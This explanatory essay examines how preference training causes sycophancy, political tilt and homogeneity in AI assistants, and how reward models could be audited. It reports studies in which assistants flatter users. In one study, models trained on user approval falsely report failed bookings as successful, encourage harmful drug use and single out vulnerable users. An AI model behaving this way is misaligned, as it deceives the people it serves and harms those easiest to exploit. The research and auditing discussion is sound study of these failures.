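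Changes that seem harmless separately can easily combine in this way. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.2. With only one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.3 and training makes flattery rarer, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and training makes flattery more common.

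The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the problem, since the flattery appeared with the new version and answers became more balanced when OpenAI restored the old one. The evidence that the thumbs-up data was responsible is much weaker. OpenAI called its view an early assessment, and it did not report in either account that it had tested the update with only the ratings removed. It also said that memory had made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, as calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. His worry is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the data caused the flattery in April.

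OpenAI tested the update before launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Those tests counted thumbs-up ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. These reflected much the same preferences as the new reward signal, so the tests were unlikely to expose a flaw in it. OpenAI's 2019 summarisation project had a similar problem. Some expert testers said the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. It had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it.

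OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose between several personalities. Offering several personalities helps people who want different things, but it won't reduce flattery much if most people pick the flattering one.

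The public reaction complicates the idea that everyone likes flattery. Users complained within days, although the test group had liked the model on average. Perhaps nearly everyone enjoys one flattering answer but tires of an assistant that admires everything they write. If so, ratings of single answers would not measure how much people dislike constant flattery.

### Where flattery comes from

Flattery may also come from pretraining. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated views, and that this tendency was about as strong before RLHF as after it. A model trained to predict human text could learn this because people often talk to others who agree with them.

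There is also evidence that preference labels contribute to sycophancy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's comparison data and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response annotators chose. Some forms of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic at the start. Shapira and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mostly observational, and note that it often fails to separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimisation algorithm. Their theorem gives conditions under which a biased reward will make agreement more common, but it can't be used to measure how much of a particular product's flattery such a reward caused.

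More recent figures suggest that flattery varies widely by subject. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 9% overall, 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, according to the company's 2026 report, as quoted by Willison. On these two subjects, an assistant usually can't check the user's account or point to a right answer. Users may also push back harder when the subject is personal. The percentages alone can't separate these explanations, or show what the rates would have been without preference training.

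### What flattery does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how often 11 models endorsed users' actions and reports three experiments on how such endorsement affects people. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

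That figure is less damning than it sounds, because the set contained only guilty verdicts and a model that answered by tossing a coin would have scored about 50%. In another set, the models endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or irresponsible actions, but this counts only responses that clearly took a side. The median model took a clear side on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so clear endorsements made up roughly one response in ten. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that models still endorsed actions far more often than people did when unclear responses were counted in other ways. All 11 were finished models, so the comparison shows how common the behaviour was but not what caused it.

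The experiments give better causal evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a flattering or a critical response. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the response | Would use it again |
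|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

A warm tone made no significant difference to people's judgments of the conflict. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but didn't protect them from its influence. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

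For the live chats, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The study had no neutral group, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty. In the imagined conflicts, other people had already judged that the user was wrong, so an apology was probably right. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The study also measured only Americans' intentions immediately after one conversation, and doesn't show what they did later.

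The researchers instructed the chatbot to flatter, so the experiments don't test whether preference training causes flattery, but they do show that people reward it. A rough calculation from the live-chat results, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve, suggests that a random rating of the flattering chatbot's quality would be higher than a random rating of the critical chatbot's about 59% of the time. In the earlier example of optimisation, an even smaller bias made agreement the usual response.

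An average like this could mean that everyone slightly prefers flattery, or that most people love it while a minority can't stand it. Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that significantly changed how much people favoured the flattering version, which is consistent with nearly everyone sharing the taste. But each participant tried only one version, so the study didn't record any individual's preference between the two.

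### Training a model on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the step that Cheng and colleagues left out. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, to earn approval from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training made the best-rated behaviour more likely and the worst-rated less likely.

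Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to falsely report a successful booking or to talk them out of the trip. In a third, it learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

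The lie about the booking fits the pattern of shared tastes, because almost anyone would rate a successful booking above a failed one. Showing users the booking record would help, but polling them more fairly wouldn't.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. These users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the vulnerable users weren't described as gullible, as long as it had some way to distinguish them.

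Averaging feedback across all users would have protected the vulnerable ones here. If the model had been unable to tell users apart, feedback from the other 98% would have outweighed feedback from the vulnerable users, and training would not have favored encouragement. This is a problem for pluralists, because the people whose preferences differ from the majority's may include those who are easiest to exploit.

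The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the trained model then steered more users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

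This is strong evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation, since the researchers started with a mostly well-behaved model and saw the behaviour emerge during training. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The results are weak evidence about how often this happens in products, because the researchers designed simulated users who rewarded bad behaviour, and they concede that one of their settings was unrealistic. Developers also have stronger models and may have better safeguards. Jiaxin Wen's experiment used human judges, who accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, but it tested reading and programming tasks where much less was at stake.

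### Whose opinions assistants reflect

People's political preferences conflict, so the choice of annotators and voting rule could matter a great deal here. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's models trained with human feedback came closer to liberal, well-educated and better-off people. One of the OpenAI models trained this way assigned more than 99% probability to approving of President Biden, which is far more uniform than the views of actual liberals. Optimisation could produce that uniformity from a modest majority, as in the goldfish example.

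But OpenAI's models had also learned from example answers that people wrote, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference labels. In 2024, David Rozado gave political orientation tests to chat models and base models. Most of the chat models scored left of centre, and the base models scored near the middle. The base models often answered incoherently, though, and a model that answers at random will also look moderate. Rozado also showed that modest training on politically selected text could move a model left or right without any preference comparisons.

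Reward models can also lean left without learning from annotators' political preferences. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT trained reward models only on data about which statements are true. These models still tended to score left-leaning statements higher, as did public reward models trained on human preferences. The base models or the factual data must have contributed. A more representative panel of annotators would correct a tilt caused by unrepresentative annotators, but it might leave this one largely in place.

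The tilt was still visible to users in 2025. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors, and that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT responses showed any sign of it. OpenAI designed that test itself and used a language model as the grader. The two results may be compatible, because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics.

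These studies measure a tilt in the answers. Testing whether that tilt changes users' opinions would require an experiment on users, like those of Cheng and colleagues.

### Whether answers have grown alike

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked dozens of models open-ended questions like those real users ask. They gave 25 of these models the same request for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Models from different companies often produced very similar text.

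Some fairly direct evidence suggests that training contributes to this. In 2023 Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write essays alone, with GPT-3 or with InstructGPT. Different writers' essays became more alike only with InstructGPT, and the text the writers wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. InstructGPT had also learned from written examples, so this comparison again doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The same year, Robert Kirk and colleagues made a narrower comparison between models trained only on examples and models that then went through RLHF. The RLHF models gave much less varied answers to the same prompt.

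In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues measured variety in creative writing after each stage of training. In one family of open models, the score fell from about 45% in the base model to 21% after training on example answers, and to 11% after preference training. Each stage roughly halved the score, so preference training caused only part of the loss.

Answers could become more alike because readers' tastes agree or because they conflict. When tastes conflict, the cause could be the blandness that Halpern and colleagues associate with the Borda count. Suppose every reader has a different favourite metaphor about time and ranks the river second. Borda picks the river, which is nobody's favourite, and training a separate model for each reader would restore variety. If every reader instead ranks the river first, any sensible voting rule picks it, and the separate models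 would all pick it too.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence of a shared taste. Among responses annotators had rated equally correct, people tended to favour the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability, which is usually the more conventional one. Jiang and colleagues also found signs of conflicting tastes. They collected 25 people's judgments of each example, and reward models matched those judgments less well where people disagreed. Personalisation would therefore probably restore some variety, but not all of it.

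Neither explanation fully accounts for the similarity between companies. The companies train their models on much of the same web text, and some also train on outputs from each other's models. Comparing their base models on the same prompts would show how much of the similarity existed before training on human feedback.

### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violent attacks. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that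 the states also allege ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves. No court has ruled on these claims.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and would keep adding safeguards. It conceded that no system can be perfect and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the alleged incidents may have happened before then. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any safer.

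The eight lawsuits aren't independent findings, because the states share the same counsel and large passages of the complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had sued separately in June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026), and Texas has reportedly sued since (Newsroom America, *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation*, 2026).

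The cases may never establish what caused the alleged behaviour. The eight states rely on consumer protection laws, which forbid a company to sell a dangerous product and lie about it. A state could therefore win by proving that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, without proving which part of the training made it unsafe. Newsroom America expects OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people harmed were in crisis long before they used it. The second argument is about whether ChatGPT caused the harm, and leaves open how training shaped its behaviour.

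If agreeableness did contribute to these harms, many users could like it even though most of the harm fell on a few. Most users lose little when an assistant praises a mediocre business plan. Someone with a delusion could lose a great deal when an assistant agrees with it, and may rate that agreement just as highly. Average ratings can't reveal this harm, because the people most at risk are few and may have no complaints.

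### Evidence that developers hold

A developer can answer many of these questions with material it already has. It can give the same prompts to copies of a model saved before and after preference training, which separates the effect of that stage from the effects of the base model and the example answers. To find out what went wrong with GPT-4o, OpenAI could retrain it with every combination of the suspect changes. Three changes would give eight versions, and comparing them would show whether the thumbs-up signal caused flattery by itself, only in combination with other changes, or not at all.

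Because A/B tests assign users to models at random, a developer could also use them to check whether the more flattering version made people more likely, months later, to rely on the assistant for emotional support or to describe delusions to it. But small tests can miss rare harms. If a new version seriously harms one user in 10,000, a test on 10,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, while a release to 500 million people would harm 50,000. Combining the results of many tests would make rare harms easier to detect.

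Even then, the developer would learn only about rates. If a certain kind of crisis were twice as common among users of the flattering version, half of the crises in that group would have been expected anyway, and the comparison couldn't identify which ones. Conversation logs and training records could provide more evidence about a particular case. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the coalition of states that subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 asked for details of sycophancy and of how the company keeps users engaged.

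Developers who record which annotator gave each label can also check whether annotators share a preference. If annotators are firmly divided over flattery, a developer could give frank answers to the people who want them, or decide openly which group to follow. If all the annotators slightly prefer flattery, the developer would have to overrule them or ask them a different question.

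## What outsiders can check

A developer can compare copies of a model from before and after preference training, but people outside the company can usually only question the finished assistant. Lambert and colleagues argued in 2023 that this approach leaves out the reward model, which turns a developer's choices about values into numbers. They wanted developers to let others inspect the reward model.

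The demand makes sense whether one sees the score as a measurement that could contain errors or as a vote whose count should be checked. The assistant's behaviour also doesn't fully reveal the scores used to train it, since a flaw in them may have little effect until the developer trains harder. Lambert and colleagues point out that outsiders can't probe a private reward model as they can a chatbot, and that a developer may reuse that model to train its next system.

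### Questions and proposals

Lambert and colleagues' questions cover the labels, the reward model and the training that follows. The table's last column suggests what someone would need in order to answer them.

| Stage | Some of their questions | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do paid annotators follow their instructions or their own values? Does judging many texts in a row change their choices? | Instructions, hiring rules and repeated labels |
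| Model | How much of a reward model's behaviour comes from the language model it started as? | Reward models built from different base models on the same labels |
| Optimisation | Does quality peak when the score does? Do the changes match the written instructions? Should a choice about healthcare count the same as one about food? | Training curves, and copies of the policy from before and after |

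Developers usually test a reward model by holding back some labels and measuring how often it predicts them. This test can't reveal conflicts hidden by pooling the labels, so Lambert and colleagues proposed test suites of controlled examples. They also proposed adversarial testing, in which researchers compare the scores of harmful and neutral texts and search for strings with strangely high scores. A policy might discover such strings during training.

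To track changes over time, they recommended *Reward Reports*, which Thomas Gilbert and others, including Lambert and Zick, had proposed in 2022. A Reward Report records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal, and how both change after release. For the GPT-4o update, an entry could have stated that OpenAI was adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, what it expected to improve, and what would make it reverse the change. OpenAI explained the new reward publicly only after it had withdrawn the update. If it had written an entry beforehand, outsiders would have known to watch for flattery from the first day.

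### Public tests of reward models

The proposal for test suites led to a public benchmark within a year. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. Many of the worse responses have a definite flaw, such as a bug in a program or an answer to a slightly different question. Of the more than 80 models tested, the best scored 89 out of 100 overall but only 77 on a set of harder chat questions.

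Choosing pairs with a known flaw avoids most of the disagreement between annotators, which had limited accuracy on older test sets to 60–70%. It also leaves out most of the questions on which people's values differ, so a reward model could identify every bug and still consistently score one side of political arguments higher.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF.

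*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, built mostly from previously unpublished user prompts. In most of it, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, though the new format could explain much of the drop. If a reward model scores the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will score the right answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time (0.9³). One part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both above any wrong answer.

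Across 113 reward models, scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with how well each model picked the best of 16 answers. The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models and found that those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 could work equally well. Some of the top scorers worked badly, mainly because they had started from a different model than the policy had. An outsider therefore can't use a reward model's benchmark score to predict how an assistant trained on it will behave.

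### Values that no annotator supplied

Benchmarks also require someone to decide the right answers in advance. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten open reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some models scored about 128,000 answers and others 256,000. The method needs only the scores, so an auditor could use it without seeing the labels or the model's parameters.

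Reward models with similar training ranked the answers very differently. The researchers also found that the models undervalued references to Black people, Jews and gay people, and that one model scored a word for Black people about as low as "killers". The researchers suggest that harmlessness training may have caused this. If most comparisons that mention a group involve abuse, a reward model could learn to penalise any mention of that group.

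Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated this difference with 54 versions of the question. They used a list of words that experts had sorted into *agency*, such as "success" and "skills", and *communion*, such as "friends" and "relationships". Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as it should if the rankings reflect values. The underlying Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before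 they were trained to follow instructions.

To compare the two families directly, the researchers used the idea behind DPO, that any policy is the ideal one for some set of scores. One can treat Llama as if it were Gemma after training on an unknown reward, and recover that reward from the ratio of their probabilities. Words that neither model would ever write can have enormous ratios, so the researchers weighted each word by its average probability:

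score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q is the probability that Llama gives it. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand scores only 0.003, while one whose probability rises from 10% to 50% scores 0.48. Of about 85,500 words and fragments in both vocabularies, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

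A final experiment tested whether preference labels remove the difference. The researchers trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same labels and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest early on, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs, largely closing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 comparisons didn't close their gap with the Llama or Gemma models.

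These results contradict the assumption that a reward model contains only the preferences in its training labels, but they don't show how large the effect is in leading products. Most of the tests used one-word answers, which ordinary preference data rarely covers, so the base model could influence the scores more than usual. The training runs also used small models and adjusted only a few added parameters. Training the whole network might erase more of the base model's influence. Some developers also have far more than 100,000 comparisons, as Meta did for Llama 2, although Anthropic's first dataset in 2022 was smaller.

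Malik and colleagues' results give developers a reason to build the reward model and the policy from the same base model. The base model's values can then influence the final policy twice, once through each. Suppose the base policy is three times as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love", and the reward model has inherited a preference for "Freedom" worth 0.5 points. With a tilt strength of 2, the ideal policy is about eight times as likely to answer "Freedom" (3 × e^(2 × 0.5)), even if no annotator compared the two words.

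### What developers have published

Researchers have much more to inspect than they did in 2023. Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models, including some they trained and released themselves. NVIDIA has published its HelpSteer preference datasets, and Zhang and colleagues published the comparisons in their Community Alignment dataset and the exact instructions for it. But Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

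The instructions matter because they determine what a label means. Zhang and colleagues told annotators to follow their own opinions instead of an external rubric. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) similarly defined "helpful" as whichever answer the annotator found more useful. Labels from these two projects are therefore evidence of the annotators' own taste, while InstructGPT's labels partly reflect how contractors understood OpenAI's rules.

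Outsiders know about those rules because OpenAI's public InstructGPT page linked to two sets of contractor instructions, the main one for the final evaluations and another for judging toxicity. In his lecture on preference data, Lambert says the labelling instructions were later deleted. He recovered a copy and put it on his book's website, but he gives no date or reason for the deletion. The main set is also an imperfect guide to the training labels, because the researchers had changed the priorities for the final evaluations.

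OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public, so people can compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated aims. But when the two differ, outsiders can't tell whether the annotators ignored their instructions, the instructions didn't match the specification, or the model failed to learn from the labels. Lambert describes the link from data to behaviour as largely unaudited.

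### Who made the decision

This secrecy also makes it hard to know whom to hold responsible. Suppose users complain that an assistant takes sides on abortion, and the company replies that the assistant learned from thousands of independent annotators. That is a partial defence if the company recruited a representative group and promised to accept its judgments, but a poor one if the company dismissed annotators who disagreed with its staff and told the rest how to decide difficult cases.

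Coyne warns that this could become "responsibility laundering", in which a developer claims to treat annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public while largely using them to extend its own judgment. A developer that did treat them as experts or representatives would share some responsibility with them, because it would have some reason not to overrule them, but one that uses them to extend its own judgment keeps all the responsibility.

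Coyne presents this as a risk and doesn't accuse any company of it. OpenAI disclosed that it had favoured InstructGPT contractors who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. It would have misled people if it had advertised the resulting judgments as the public's.

A company could also misattribute inherited values in good faith. For example, it might credit its annotators for an assistant's emphasis on freedom that came from choosing Llama over Gemma as the base model. Only a test like Christian and colleagues' would reveal the mistake.

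### Reasons for secrecy, and a limited audit

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. According to Lambert's textbook, a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000, and standard contracts often forbid open release. If a developer published the labels or the reward model, a competitor could train on them without paying. Individual labels might also identify the people who gave them.

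Gaming is also a concern, because anyone with a copy of a reward model could search for text that it scores far too highly, and developers can tune their models to a published test. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which suggests that some developers may have tuned their models to the first version.

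Most of these objections to publication don't apply to a confidential audit. An auditor could submit unpublished test items to the reward model on the developer's computers and receive only the scores. Testing Christian and colleagues' 263 agency and communion words on all 54 prompts would require 14,202 scores. The auditor could also score pairs of answers that differ only in length, in agreement with the user or in the group they mention. To check that the developer had supplied the right reward model, the auditor could test whether it reproduces the recorded scores of responses drawn at random from the training records.

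The auditor would also need the annotators' instructions, the rules for hiring and dismissing them, and a random sample of their comparisons. New annotators could then label the sample using the same instructions. If they agreed with each other much more often than with the original labels, something besides the written instructions had probably influenced the original annotators. If the sample had 1,000 comparisons that took ten minutes each, as WebGPT's did, one new label for each would cost between about $4,700 and $15,000 at the $28 to $90 an hour that Zhang and colleagues' annotators earned. That is 1% to 3% of a $500,000 contract. Measuring agreement between the new annotators would require at least a second label for some of the comparisons.

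Some developers have no separate reward model to test. If a model was trained with DPO and its starting model is available, an auditor can test the implicit scores, as RewardBench did. If another language model judged the responses, the auditor could test that model and read the principles it applied.

The auditor could publish error rates and any biases found while keeping the labels, the reward model and the test items private. Existing contracts might forbid even confidential access to the labels, but developers could negotiate for it in new ones. Developers could also publish their instructions to annotators. These might give competitors a few ideas, but they contain no personal data, and OpenAI published some of its own in 2022.
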